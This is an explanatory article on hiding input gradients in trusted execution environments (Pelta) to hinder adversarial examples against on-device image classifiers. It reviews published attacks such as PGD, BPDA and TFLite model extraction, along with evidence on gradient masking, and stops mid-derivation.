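# Hiding gradients in local model copies to hinder transferable adversarial examples

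## Adversarial examples, gradients and local copies

Hiding gradients in local copies is a defence for machine-learning models that run on many devices. Anyone who controls one device can examine its copy of the model, work out how the output changes with each input value (the input gradient), and use this to build inputs that fool the same model on every other device. The defence withholds the input gradient. Its most concrete form is Pelta, which runs a model's first layers inside a protected area of the processor. Queyrut, Bromberg and Schiavoni introduced it in *Pelta* (2023), and Queyrut, Schiavoni and Felber tried it on more models and against more attacks in *Mitigating Adversarial Attacks in Federated Learning with Trusted Execution Environments* (2023). Both papers test it on image classifiers.

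### Small changes that fool a classifier

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly, within a set limit, to make a model get it wrong. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) introduced the term and showed that alterations too small to see could change a network's answer. Random noise does far less damage. On images of handwritten digits, adversarial perturbations with a standard deviation of about 0.06 (on a pixel scale of 0 to 1) reduced a simple classifier's accuracy to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, but the classifier still got 51% of them right.

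The usual way to set the limit is to cap the change to any single input value. If $x$ is the original image, written as a list of pixel values, $y$ its correct label and $f$ the classifier, then $x'$ is an adversarial example when

$$\max_i |x'_i - x_i| \le \varepsilon \quad\text{and}\quad f(x') \ne y = f(x).$$

For CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small colour photographs in ten classes, a common choice is $\varepsilon = 0.031$ on the 0 to 1 scale. That is about 8 of the 255 steps in an 8-bit image, so a pixel value of 120 may change to anything from 112 to 128. Queyrut and colleagues use this $\varepsilon$ for CIFAR-10 and double it for the larger photographs of ImageNet. These limits are conventions for how much change a person will overlook, and a model that resists attacks at one $\varepsilon$ may fail at a slightly larger one.

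*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) helped explain why such small changes are enough. When a single unit computes a weighted sum $w \cdot x$, a perturbation $\eta$ shifts the sum by $w \cdot \eta$. If no input may change by more than $\varepsilon$, the shift is largest when $\eta_i = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w_i)$ for every $i$. With $n$ inputs and weights of average magnitude $m$, this shift is $\varepsilon m n$. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so at $\varepsilon = 0.031$ the sum moves by about 95 times the average weight magnitude, although no value changes by more than 8 steps. With random noise, positive and negative contributions tend to cancel, so the attacker needs the right sign for each value.

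### The input gradient

The gradient supplies those signs. A deep network is a chain of layers: write $u_0 = x$ for the input and $u_i = f_i(u_{i-1})$ for the output of layer $i$, up to $u_n$. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ is a number that grows as the network's output moves away from the correct label. Each layer has a Jacobian $J_i$, the matrix of derivatives of its outputs with respect to its inputs, and the chain rule multiplies the Jacobians together:

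$$\nabla_x \mathcal{L} = J_1^{\top} J_2^{\top} \cdots J_n^{\top}\, \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial u_n}.$$

Backpropagation evaluates this product from right to left. It starts with the derivative of the loss with respect to the network's output, multiplies it by the transposed Jacobian of the last layer, then by that of the layer before, and so on. The final multiplication, by $J_1^{\top}$, gives the gradient with respect to the pixels. For a layer that computes $Wu + b$, the Jacobian is the weight matrix $W$. If a ReLU follows, which replaces negative values with zero, the combined Jacobian is $W$ with the rows whose outputs were negative set to zero. When several later operations use the same value, as happens in transformers, backpropagation adds the gradient contributions from each branch.

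Training uses the same backward pass to compute the parameter gradient, the derivative of the loss with respect to the weights, and then changes the weights to lower the loss. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the input to raise the loss.

Switching off gradient computation on the device does not stop this. A phone that only runs the model forwards never produces an input gradient, but Queyrut and colleagues point out that an attacker can calculate one from the weights and intermediate values. A defender therefore has to withhold some of these, and one missing factor is enough to leave the product above incomplete. Pelta withholds $J_1$, the factor next to the input, and the values that would reveal it.

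### How attackers use it

The simplest attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues proposed. It takes one step of the full permitted size:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(f(x), y)\big).$$

For logistic regression, a model with a single layer of weights, this step is exactly the worst perturbation the cap allows. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%, and the attack raised that rate to 99% at $\varepsilon = 0.25$. In a deep network, the gradient changes as the input moves, so one long step can overshoot or go in the wrong direction.

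Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many short steps and recomputes the gradient at each new point:

$$x^{(t+1)} = \Pi_\varepsilon\Big(x^{(t)} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{x} \mathcal{L}(f(x^{(t)}), y)\big)\Big).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size, and $\Pi_\varepsilon$ clips each value to within $\varepsilon$ of the original. Attackers also clip the pixels to the valid range from 0 to 1. Queyrut and colleagues run 20 steps of 0.00155, which total 0.031, the maximum change allowed.

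PGD is the standard attack for testing robustness largely because of *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017). Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. From this they conjectured that an attacker who relies only on input gradients will not find much better adversarial examples than PGD does. The conjecture does not cover attackers who use other information.

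Three refinements recur in tests of shielding:

- The momentum method of Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, adds a running sum of past gradients, which steadies the direction.
- Auto-PGD, from Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, adjusts the step size as the attack proceeds.
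- The attack that Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, devised minimises the size of the perturbation together with a term for how wrong the classification is, where PGD works up to a fixed cap.

All of them ask for a fresh input gradient at every step.

The measure of success is robust accuracy, the share of inputs a model still classifies correctly under a given attack. Queyrut and colleagues start from 1,000 images that the model classifies correctly, so robust accuracy without an attack is 100%. PGD reduced it to between 0.0% and 2.1% on six unprotected CIFAR-10 models, and Auto-PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack reduced it to zero. The result depends heavily on the attack. One of the six models, a large convolutional network called BiT-M-R101x3, kept 84.8% under the one-step FGSM but 0.0% under PGD. A high figure may also reflect gradient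 masking, in which a model's gradients are useless to the attacker even though adversarial examples still exist.

### Transfer

Adversarial examples often work on models they were not made for, a property called transfer. Szegedy and colleagues reported it along with the original discovery of adversarial examples. They crafted examples against each of six digit classifiers and tested them on the other five. Each set produced an error rate of 100% on its own target and between 2% and 87.1% on the other classifiers.

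Goodfellow and colleagues attribute this transfer to the same near-linear behaviour that makes small perturbations effective. A perturbation works if it is large enough and points broadly along the victim model's gradient, and models that learn the same task tend to arrive at similar weights. They tested this by feeding examples crafted on a deep network to a much simpler linear classifier. When both models misclassified an example, the linear one chose the same wrong class 84.6% of the time. They concede that linearity does not explain every shared mistake.

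Adversarial examples crafted on one model fool a different model only some of the time, and how often depends on the pair of models and on the attack. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, crafted examples on ResNet-50, a convolutional network, with a perturbation limit of 16/255, twice the CIFAR-10 value above. The table gives their success rates on ResNet-50 itself, on VGG-16 (another convolutional network) and on ViT, a vision transformer, which splits the image into patches and relates them to one another.

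| Attack | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, one step | 49.2% | 54.6% | 11.9% |
| Iterated FGSM | 99.6% | 36.5% | 7.5% |
| With momentum | 99.9% | 57.9% | 14.5% |
| OPS | 99.8% | 98.8% | 90.6% |

Iterating makes the attack nearly perfect against the model used to compute it but less effective against other models, because the perturbation comes to fit the peculiarities of that one model. OPS, which averages over many randomly transformed versions of the computation, largely removes that weakness, so a difference in architecture is unreliable protection. Transfer also depends on the task. In medical imaging, *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) found transfer of 91.1% to 93.4% among vision transformers and 72% to 82.4% among convolutional networks.

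An adversarial example doesn't have to generalise to a different model to work on an identical copy. If two devices hold the same weights and run the same operations, they compute the same function, so an input that fools one also fools the other. The robust accuracy an attacker measures on the local copy is therefore the robust accuracy of the whole fleet, and it was close to zero for the unprotected models above.

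The exception is systems that use randomness, either to alter each input before classifying it or to choose which of several models to run. Different chips may also round numbers differently, which could change the classification of an example on the boundary between two classes. An attacker can guard against this by pushing the example further across.

An identical copy must have the same weights, not just the same architecture and training procedure. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on adversarial examples to make it more robust, then attacked it with seven steps of PGD. Its accuracy was 87.3% with no attack and 50.0% when the attack used its own gradients. Accuracy was 64.2% when the examples came from a second network with the same architecture and training procedure but a separate random initialization, and 86.0% when the second network had been trained only on ordinary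 images. Using the exact weights therefore lowered accuracy by about 14 points more than using a second network trained the same way, though that network still caused more than half of the full drop.

### Where local copies come from

Ordinary software distribution creates many identical local copies of a model. A phone app that recognises plants or reads cheques may include its model in the installation file, so everyone on the same version has the same weights. Car makers load the same perception model into every car on a production line. Cameras, smart-home hubs and medical devices often run a model locally too, because sending every image to a server would be slow or would expose private data.

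Federated learning lets many devices improve a shared model without handing over their data. In each round, a server sends a copy of the current model to the participating devices, called clients. Each client computes parameter gradients on its own data and returns only the resulting update. The server combines the updates, in the simplest case by averaging them, and broadcasts the new model to every client. The clients' weights drift apart slightly as each trains on its own data, then match again after the next broadcast. Because every client holds a copy of the model, it normally has white-box access, meaning that an attacker in its position can see the weights and internal values.

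Queyrut and colleagues describe a possible attack. A client joins the federation and receives the model. The attacker copies the model from the client device's memory and uses the copy to design stickers that fool it, testing them offline for as long as necessary. None of this disturbs the protocol, so the client looks like an ordinary participant to the server. The attacker then puts the stickers on road signs. A passing vehicle that runs the same model photographs a sign, misreads it, and may cause an accident.

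The sketch is a conjecture, and it is harder to carry out than the digital version, in which the attacker submits an altered image file to the victim copy. Two identical models give the same answer to the same pixel values, but a camera on the road records different pixels each time because distance, angle and light vary. A sticker can also change pixels by any amount within a small area, whereas Queyrut and colleagues ran their experiments on digital images with a limit on pixel changes and did not test stickers. *Vision Transformers* (2025) reports that patches designed against convolutional object detectors also fooled transformer classifiers, which is some evidence that physical-style attacks carry over between models.

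### Trusted execution environments

A trusted execution environment (TEE), or enclave, is a processor area whose memory the rest of the device should not be able to read. Arm TrustZone, common in phones and embedded boards, divides the processor into a normal world, which runs the operating system and apps, and a secure world with its own memory. Software in the normal world can send data to the secure world and receive a result, but it cannot read the secure world's memory, even with administrator rights. With Intel SGX, a single program sets aside an enclave within its own memory, and the processor encrypts the contents and blocks access from everything outside, including the operating system. Enclaves therefore restrict even the device's owner, who can normally inspect whatever runs on it. Queyrut and colleagues put a TrustZone enclave at up to 30 MB in some settings, against more than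 500 MB for many large transformers, so a designer usually has to choose which part of a model to hide. Enclaves also slow computation, and researchers have broken into them.

Attestation lets a remote party check what code is running in an enclave before trusting it. The hardware, or trusted software that starts with it, computes a cryptographic fingerprint of the enclave's code and signs it with a key that the device's owner cannot extract. A server compares the fingerprint with the one it expects and verifies the signature. It sends secrets, such as the weights of a model's first layers, only after both checks pass, and encrypts them so that only that enclave can decrypt them. Without attestation, an attacker could run a program that imitates the enclave and collect the weights. A valid attestation does not show that the code is free of bugs, and it does not restrict the inputs that the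 device's owner feeds to the code.

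## Why hidden gradients do not make a model robust

Running a model's first layers in an enclave does not change the label it gives any image, so an image that fooled the model before still fools it. An adversarial example only has to stay within $\varepsilon$ of the original image and fool the classifier, and a gradient is just a fast way to find one.

A toy classifier could take one number between 0 and 1, round it down to one decimal place and answer "yes" if the result is at least 0.5. The rounding step has a slope of zero everywhere except at its jumps. An attacker who starts from 0.49 with $\varepsilon = 0.03$ therefore computes a gradient of zero, and PGD never moves. But 0.52 is within the limit and gets the opposite answer. An attacker who tries both ends of the permitted range finds 0.52 within two attempts.

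Gomes (2022), in *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, contrasts robust models, in which the boundary between two classes is further from the image, with models that only distort their gradients. In the latter, the boundary is still close by, but the gradient no longer points towards it.

### Gradient masking

The term for this, "gradient masking", comes from *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, Jha and colleagues, 2016), which applied it to defences that produce a model without useful gradients. One example is a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each input the label of the closest training example, so its output changes only in jumps. The paper objected that an attacker can still find the directions in which the model is sensitive by other means.

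To show this, Papernot and colleagues gave an attacker only the labels that the target model returned. The attacker trained a substitute model on those labels, ran FGSM on the substitute and submitted the resulting adversarial examples to the target. As defended targets, they trained two digit classifiers on both ordinary images and FGSM examples, one with $\varepsilon = 0.15$ and the other with $\varepsilon = 0.3$. The table gives the share of adversarial examples that each target misclassified.

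| $\varepsilon$ in training | $\varepsilon$ in the attack | FGSM on the target itself | FGSM on the substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.3 | 10.12% | 38.54% |
| 0.15 | 0.4 | 43.29% | 71.25% |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.91% | 1.31% |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 29.56% | 10.30% |

The model trained at 0.15 did worse against the attacker who knew less, because its own gradients were misleading while the substitute's pointed in directions that worked for the attack. The highest figure, 71.25%, required an attack at $\varepsilon = 0.4$, a very visible change on a scale of 0 to 1.

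The substitute attack had little success against the model trained at 0.3. Papernot and colleagues concluded that training against larger perturbations does stop this attack. That conclusion is less well supported than the first, because every attack in the table takes a single step. A model trained on single-step examples can learn to resist only single-step attacks. In a test by Gomes, a CIFAR-10 network trained on FGSM examples had 77% accuracy under FGSM and 0% under PGD.

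Papernot and colleagues also attacked defensive distillation, which trains a network on another network's softened output probabilities. FGSM largely failed when they ran it directly on the distilled model, but succeeded when they ran it on a substitute. They attribute this to distillation flattening the gradients around the training images, since the substitute was trained without distillation.

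### Obfuscated gradients

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) gave the best-known demonstration that masking fails. They examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that were claimed to withstand a white-box attacker but had no mathematical guarantee. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, the paper's term for masking that results from how a defence is built. The researchers broke six of the seven completely and one partly. They also sorted the causes of obfuscated gradients into three kinds.

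Shattered gradients are missing or wrong because some step is not differentiable or is numerically unstable. Compressing an image as a JPEG or reducing its number of colour levels before classifying it shatters gradients. The strongest defences in one set of such input transformations kept over 60% accuracy on ImageNet in their inventors' tests, but Athalye and colleagues reduced that to 0%.

Stochastic gradients arise when a defence makes random choices each time it runs. One of the nine resized every image to a random size and padded it at random, so a gradient from one run was a poor guide to the next. The remedy is Expectation over Transformation (EOT), which averages the gradient over many random draws $t$:

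$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_{t}\big[f(t(x))\big] = \mathbb{E}_{t}\big[\nabla_x f(t(x))\big].$$

The inventors had reduced their own defence to 32.8% accuracy and dismissed a stronger attack as computationally impossible. EOT brought it to 0%.

Gradients can vanish or explode when a defence runs a network many times before classifying, because the product of Jacobians over such a long computation can shrink towards zero or grow out of control. PixelDefend, which uses a generative model to clean each image first, had a reported accuracy of 46% on CIFAR-10, which fell to 9% under attack. The attack partly succeeded against Defense-GAN, a similar defence tested on digits, fooling it 45% of the time.

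The two remaining defences both used adversarial training, which trains the model on adversarial examples. Athalye and colleagues could not reduce the accuracy of either below the claimed level. The version by Mądry and colleagues kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at $\varepsilon = 0.031$, even when the attacker had full access to its weights and gradients.

### Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation

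Athalye and colleagues dealt with shattered gradients, and with PixelDefend, by a method they named Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). Suppose layer $f_i$ has no useful derivative. The attacker picks a differentiable function $g$ that gives roughly the same output, runs the real $f_i$ on the forward pass, and uses the derivative of $g$ on the backward pass:

$$\nabla_x \mathcal{L} \approx J_1^{\top} \cdots J_{i-1}^{\top}\, \tilde{J}_i^{\top}\, J_{i+1}^{\top} \cdots J_n^{\top}\, \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial u_n}, \qquad \tilde{J}_i = \left.\frac{\partial g}{\partial u}\right|_{u = u_{i-1}}.$$

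In the toy classifier, rounding is the bad layer. Rounding hardly changes a number, so the attacker can approximate it with $g(u) = u$, whose slope is 1. The correct output at 0.49 is "no", and the loss grows as the rounded value rises, so the approximate gradient is positive. One step of 0.03 in that direction gives 0.52, and the real classifier outputs "yes".

Thermometer encoding, another of the nine defences, needs a different stand-in. It replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so with ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Entry $k$ is 1 if the pixel value $p$ exceeds $k/10$. Athalye and colleagues substituted $\min(\max(p - k/10,\, 0),\, 1)$, which has a slope of 1 for every level below the pixel's value and 0 for the rest. For 0.66, the pixel's gradient is then the sum of the gradients at the first six entries. The inventors' attack had left such a model with 50% accuracy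 at $\varepsilon = 0.031$, while BPDA left it with 1% at half that limit.

BPDA usually takes more iterations than ordinary PGD because its gradients are approximate. It also works much better when the attacker keeps the real layer on the forward pass. When $g$ replaced the layer on both passes, the attack was many times weaker against thermometer encoding and failed against PixelDefend. The attacker must therefore be able to run the layer. Someone who holds a device with an enclave can do that, but they would still need to find a good $g$ for layers with secret weights.

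### Warning signs

Some defences mask gradients without their designers noticing. Athalye and colleagues list five signs that this has happened:

- One-step attacks beat iterative ones. An iterative attack can start with the same step and then improve on it, so if it does worse it has probably got stuck.
- Black-box attacks beat white-box ones. The white-box attacker has everything the black-box attacker has, plus the gradients. If ignoring the gradients works better, they are misleading.
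- Attacks with no limit on the perturbation fail on some images. An unlimited attacker can turn every image into the same grey square, which no classifier can label correctly, so any failure is the attack's.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where the gradient attack found none. Trying 100,000 random points near an image is a very inefficient search, and a working gradient should outdo it.
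- Raising $\varepsilon$ does not raise the success rate. Every change allowed under a small limit is also allowed under a larger one, so a competent attack gains from the extra room.

In *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024) describe a model that shows several of these signs. They put a small denoising network in front of an already trained classifier and trained only the front part, for one epoch or less. The combined model was fully differentiable and had no randomness, which gave little obvious reason to suspect masking. On CIFAR-10 it kept 88% accuracy under PGD and 75% under the gradient attacks in AutoAttack, the standard test suite built around Auto-PGD. Its accuracy fell to 1% under Square, which tries random changes without using gradients, and to 0% under BPDA with the front part treated as the identity.

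A gradient-free attack is not a complete check, though. When Boytsov and colleagues had the system choose at random among three such models for each query, accuracy under the gradient-free Square attack rose to 74%, but BPDA still reduced it to 3%.

A defence can also pass most of the checks and still mask its gradients. Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *Guidance Through Surrogate*, traced one cause to label smoothing, which trains a model to be less than fully confident in the right answer. They combined it with single-step adversarial training from large random starting points. Raising the amount of smoothing, with nothing else changed, took accuracy under PGD from 0% to about 75%. They suspected the same of Feature Scatter, a published defence that uses label smoothing. The measurements that Gomes made bear them out:

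| Attack on Feature Scatter, $\varepsilon = 8/255$ unless stated | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| FGSM | 71.5% |
| PGD | 67.5% |
| SPSA (uses no gradients) | 67.0% |
| PGD, $\varepsilon = 16/255$ | 61.5% |
| PGD, no limit | 0.0% |
| AutoAttack | 39.0% |

PGD beats FGSM, the gradient-free attack does not do noticeably better than PGD, and the unlimited attack always succeeds. The only hint of hidden gradients is that doubling $\varepsilon$ lowered the model's accuracy by just 6 points, compared with at least 26 points for each of nine other published defences. AutoAttack then lowered accuracy by almost 30 points more than PGD had.

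### Measuring masking

Gomes looked for a measure that would show how much a model masks its gradients as well as whether it does. The two that worked best both use cosine similarity, which is 1 for two perturbations in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. One compares the FGSM and PGD perturbations for the same image. The other compares the perturbations after consecutive PGD iterations to see how much the attack changes direction.

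On the first measure, a PGD-trained network scored 0.72, Feature Scatter 0.48, and the FGSM-trained network mentioned above 0.07. But an undefended network scored 0.06, and PGD broke it completely. A low score therefore shows that the gradient changes quickly as the input changes, which hinders one-step attacks but may not hinder iterative ones. The score means little without an accuracy figure and a robust model of the same architecture for comparison.

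A more direct approach is to test the attack on a model that certainly has adversarial examples. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) did this in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, for a defence that combines predictions from several noisy, resized versions of an image and from several layers of the network. They retrained the last layer so that every test input had an adversarial example nearby, then ran the attack that the defence's inventors had used. The attack found only 60% of these examples, so it was too weak to support a claim of robustness.

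Zhang and colleagues then built a stronger attack in stages. AutoAttack had reduced the defence's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 61.8%, and a long run of PGD reduced it to 54.0%. They next replaced the rule for combining predictions with a plain average, computed adversarial examples on that altered model and transferred them to the real one, which reduced accuracy to 32.6%. Averaging over the randomness lowered it to 27.5%, and taking more steps with a different loss function lowered it to 11.3%. These figures come from 100 images and correct an earlier version of the work, in which a bug let the perturbations exceed the limit.

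Recent papers still report gradient masking. *Keep It Real* (2025) examined defences that compress and rebuild an image before classifying it. Replacing one defence's gradient with random noise barely changed the attack's results, which suggests that the gradient had carried no useful information. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) found gradients of exactly zero in classifiers that read marks on ballots. The models were so confident that the gradient calculation failed numerically, and a modified loss function avoided the problem. *Auto-ART* (2026), a survey of the field, finds no single procedure for detecting masking that covers deterministic models, randomised models and newer kinds of system.

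A model with shielded layers masks its gradients deliberately, so its designer doesn't need a detector to find the masking. Anyone who can switch the enclave off can measure how robust the model is without it. In the Pelta experiments, PGD left the unprotected CIFAR-10 models with almost no robust accuracy, so nearly all of their robust accuracy with the enclave on comes from hiding gradients from the attacker.

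### Does secrecy change the argument?

The best counterargument in favour of enclaves is that the attacks of 2018 assumed full knowledge of each defence, apart from its random choices at run time. Athalye and colleagues considered only defences presented as secure against white-box attacks, and left out one presented as secure only against black-box attacks. They could write a smooth approximation of thermometer encoding because they knew its formula. An enclave hides the weights of the shielded layers, so the attacker cannot simply look up what to approximate. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) similarly notes that successful adaptive attacks have mostly assumed full access to the model, and that few researchers have studied adaptive attacks without it.

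This is a fair reply, and the count of seven in nine does not apply to enclaves. Athalye and colleagues accept that a defender may keep some things secret, including weights. They note that one of the defences they broke, which rebuilds images from patches of clean ones, may be stronger against an attacker who doesn't know its details. In their view, a credible threat model should still assume that the attacker knows the architecture and training algorithm and can query the model. They also reject artificial caps on computing power, since an attack that takes ten seconds instead of one still succeeds.

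In *Stochastic Substitute Training*, Hashemi, Cusack and Keller (2018) attacked models with masked gradients while seeing only their logits, the raw class scores before conversion to probabilities. The attacker knew neither the weights nor which defence was in place. One target blanked out a random half of each digit image. Its inventors had reported that it resisted 71.44% of adversarial examples at a perturbation limit of $\varepsilon = 0.25$, but it resisted only 6% of those from the new attack at the same limit.

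They also fooled a model with thermometer encoding on all 100 images they tried, this time without capping the change to each pixel. The average perturbation had a Euclidean length of 2.79, well above the 1.72 produced by changing all 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image by the usual limit of 0.031. Older attacks that saw only labels often failed against the same defences or needed changes so large that a person would struggle to read the image, so secrecy did hinder the attacker.

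A current defence for remote services goes further and feeds the attacker misleading directions. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) reports that it resisted two adaptive attacks, one of them based on EOT. EOT relies on averaging, which removes random noise but not a bias that always points the same way. Two attacks are limited evidence, however, and these attackers see only scores, while someone who holds a copy with shielded first layers also sees the weights and internal values of every unshielded layer.

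With an enclave, the attacker has to recover the secret or find a way around it, and either may take many queries and a lot of computation. A remote service can charge for queries or block a suspicious account, but attackers with the model on their own device can run as many free queries as they have time for, without anyone else seeing them.

Hidden weights are also a weaker secret than a cryptographic key, because every answer from the model gives some information about the function they help compute. A good cipher's output gives no practical help in finding its key. If all copies share the same hidden weights, an attacker who recovers them from one device has the gradient for every copy.

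## Deciding what the holder of a copy must not see

A designer who wants to keep the input gradient from an attacker has five main options, each leaving the attacker with less to work with than the one before. In all five, the attacker still controls the device, chooses the inputs and sees at least the final label.

| What the defender does | What the attacker keeps | Route to an adversarial example |
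|---|---|---|
| Stops the device from storing gradients | All weights, intermediate values and scores | Calculate the exact gradient |
| Ships the model in an inference-only file | The same, in an awkward format | Convert the file, then calculate |
| Runs some layers in an enclave | The clear layers, whatever passes in and out of the enclave, and the scores | Calculate through the clear layers and approximate the rest |
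| Runs the whole model in an enclave and returns scores | A score per class for any input | Estimate the gradient from changes in the scores, or train a substitute |
| Does the same but returns only a label | A label for any input | Search for the boundary between classes, or train a substitute |

### Gradients the device does not store

The first option protects nothing, because the attacker can still calculate the gradient from the weights, as a network with two inputs shows. Suppose its first layer multiplies the input by

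$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & -1 \\ 1 & -4 \end{pmatrix}$$

and applies a ReLU, and its last layer adds up the two results with weights 3 and 5 to give a score. For the input (0.5, 0.2), the multiplication gives 0.8 and −0.3, and the ReLU turns −0.3 into 0. Only the first unit is active, so the gradient of the score is 3 × (2, −1) = (6, −3). To raise the score, the attacker increases the first input and decreases the second. Every number in that calculation is either a weight or a value from the forward pass.

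For a real network, the attacker loads the weights into a framework such as PyTorch, which differentiates the network automatically. The attacker can do this on another computer, so it doesn't matter what the phone's own software can compute.

Encrypting the model file doesn't solve the problem either, since the app has to decrypt the model to run it. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026), a review of attacks and defences, describes DeMistify, a tool that extracts models from apps and writes scripts to run them. It worked on 1,250 of 1,511 popular mobile apps. The review concludes that encryption and code obfuscation are insufficient against it.

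### Inference-only files

Many phone apps store their models in formats meant only for running them, the most popular being TensorFlow Lite (TFLite). For some years, researchers attacked TFLite models only through substitute models, because the format does not support gradients. In *Investigating White-Box Attacks for On-Device Models*, Zhou, Gao and colleagues (2024) tested whether this lack of support really prevented direct gradient-based attacks.

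Several features of TFLite make it hard to compute gradients from a local model copy. TFLite has no function that returns gradients or intermediate outputs. It often stores weights as 8-bit integers, which PyTorch and ordinary TensorFlow cannot differentiate. It also has operators that other frameworks lack, and developers can add their own. But a TFLite file still contains the model's architecture and weights.

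Zhou and colleagues collected 173,905 Google Play apps and extracted 244 TFLite models from them. They first tried existing tools, which convert a model to an exchange format called ONNX and from there to PyTorch. This worked for 16 models. They then built a tool called REOM, which repairs the ONNX version before the second conversion:

- It turns integer weights back into decimals. TFLite stores a scale $s$ and a zero point $z$ with the weights, and an integer $q$ stands for the weight $s(q - z)$. With a scale of 0.02 and a zero point of 128, for example, 140 stands for 0.24.
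- It replaces TFLite's own operators with combinations of standard ones. The step that converts intermediate values to integers becomes a division, an addition and a clip. This leaves out the rounding, much as BPDA does on the backward pass.
- For a custom or outdated operator, it looks for a standard one with a similar name, runs both on 100 random inputs and accepts the match if the outputs are close enough.

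REOM converted 226 of the 244 models, or 92.6%. The 18 failures all came from custom or outdated operators for which it found no match. On nine image classifiers, the converted model's accuracy stayed within 1.36 percentage points of the original's.

The researchers then ran PGD on the converted copies of these nine classifiers and tested the resulting images on the original TFLite models. For comparison, they also attacked the originals using substitutes, which were similar public models that they trained further on relevant images. The table gives the share of images that fooled the original model for four of the nine, with the converted copy first and the substitute second.

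| Classifier | Perturbation 0.01 | Perturbation 0.1 | Perturbation 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 89.03% / 4.56% | 96.14% / 5.62% | 99.65% / 10.23% |
| Plants | 72.31% / 2.64% | 80.40% / 19.59% | 99.92% / 41.40% |
| Sign language | 0.60% / 0% | 31.05% / 2.74% | 100% / 12.42% |
| Plant disease | 0.80% / 0% | 14.79% / 0.36% | 100% / 1.96% |

The paper's headline result is a rise in the attack's success rate from 10.23% to 89.03% with perturbations a hundred times smaller. Both figures are for the ImageNet model, and they compare the substitute at its largest perturbation with the converted copy at its smallest. ImageNet was also the most favourable case. At the smallest size, the attack with exact gradients fooled four of the nine models less than 3% of the time. The results at the largest size are firmer evidence that converting the file is worth an attacker's effort. There, the attack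 with exact gradients fooled all nine models at least 96% of the time, while attacks using substitutes succeeded between 2% and 41% of the time.

The perturbation sizes are Euclidean distances, and the smallest, 0.01, is hard to interpret. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, it would allow at most six of them to change by one 8-bit step. The researchers may have scaled the distance differently, so the table is a better guide to the gap between the two attacks than to how visible the changes are.

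REOM could not convert some models, which suggests using unusual operators as a defence. Zhou and colleagues also suggest splitting a model across several files or disguising the operators' names. They expected their method to fail on models compiled with TVM, a tool that turns a network into low-level code, though they thought new conversion rules might fix this. Tsiatsikas and colleagues report that another tool, REDLC, has since recovered 18 common models from TVM-compiled code with 99% accuracy, and that adversarial attacks built on the recovered models lowered the targets' accuracy by 88.65% on average. An obscure format therefore delays attackers until someone works out the conversion and builds a tool that others can use.

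### Partial and complete enclaves

An enclave differs in that it hides the numbers themselves. If the first few layers run inside it, the attacker can still backpropagate from the loss to the first layer outside it. This gives the adjoint, the gradient of the loss with respect to that layer's input. To turn the adjoint into changes to pixels, the attacker needs the Jacobians of the shielded layers. The attacker can also send any image into the enclave and read the output, and so can experiment on the shielded layers without seeing their weights.

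Putting the whole model inside takes away the adjoint too. If the enclave returns a score for each class, the attacker can compute the loss from the scores and measure how it responds to small changes. For pixel $i$ and a small step $h$,

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial x_i} \approx \frac{\mathcal{L}(x + h e_i) - \mathcal{L}(x)}{h},$$

where $e_i$ is 1 at pixel value $i$ and 0 everywhere else. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so one estimate takes 3,073 queries, and 20 steps of PGD take about 61,000. That is the crudest method, and others need far fewer. Rounding the scores makes the small differences harder to measure.

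When the model returns only labels, a small change to the image usually doesn't change the output. The Boundary attack instead starts from a badly altered image that the model already gets wrong and moves it towards the original, keeping each step only if the label stays wrong. Zhou and colleagues ran this attack and another that needs no gradients on both the original TFLite models and the converted copies. The success rates were similar, as expected for attacks that use only the model's outputs.

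Putting the whole model in an enclave also doesn't stop an attacker from training a substitute. In one study that Tsiatsikas and colleagues reviewed, attackers trained substitutes on inputs and outputs recorded from ten real apps and fooled the apps 66.6% of the time on average.

Returning less information also limits legitimate uses, because an app needs scores to show its three best guesses or warn the user when it is unsure. And many large models would not fit in a phone's enclave.

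### Parameter gradients and input gradients

Several earlier systems run part of a model in an enclave to hide gradients, but most of them protect training data. The two purposes call for different layers. For a layer that computes $z = Wu + b$, let $\delta$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to $z$. Then, for one training example,

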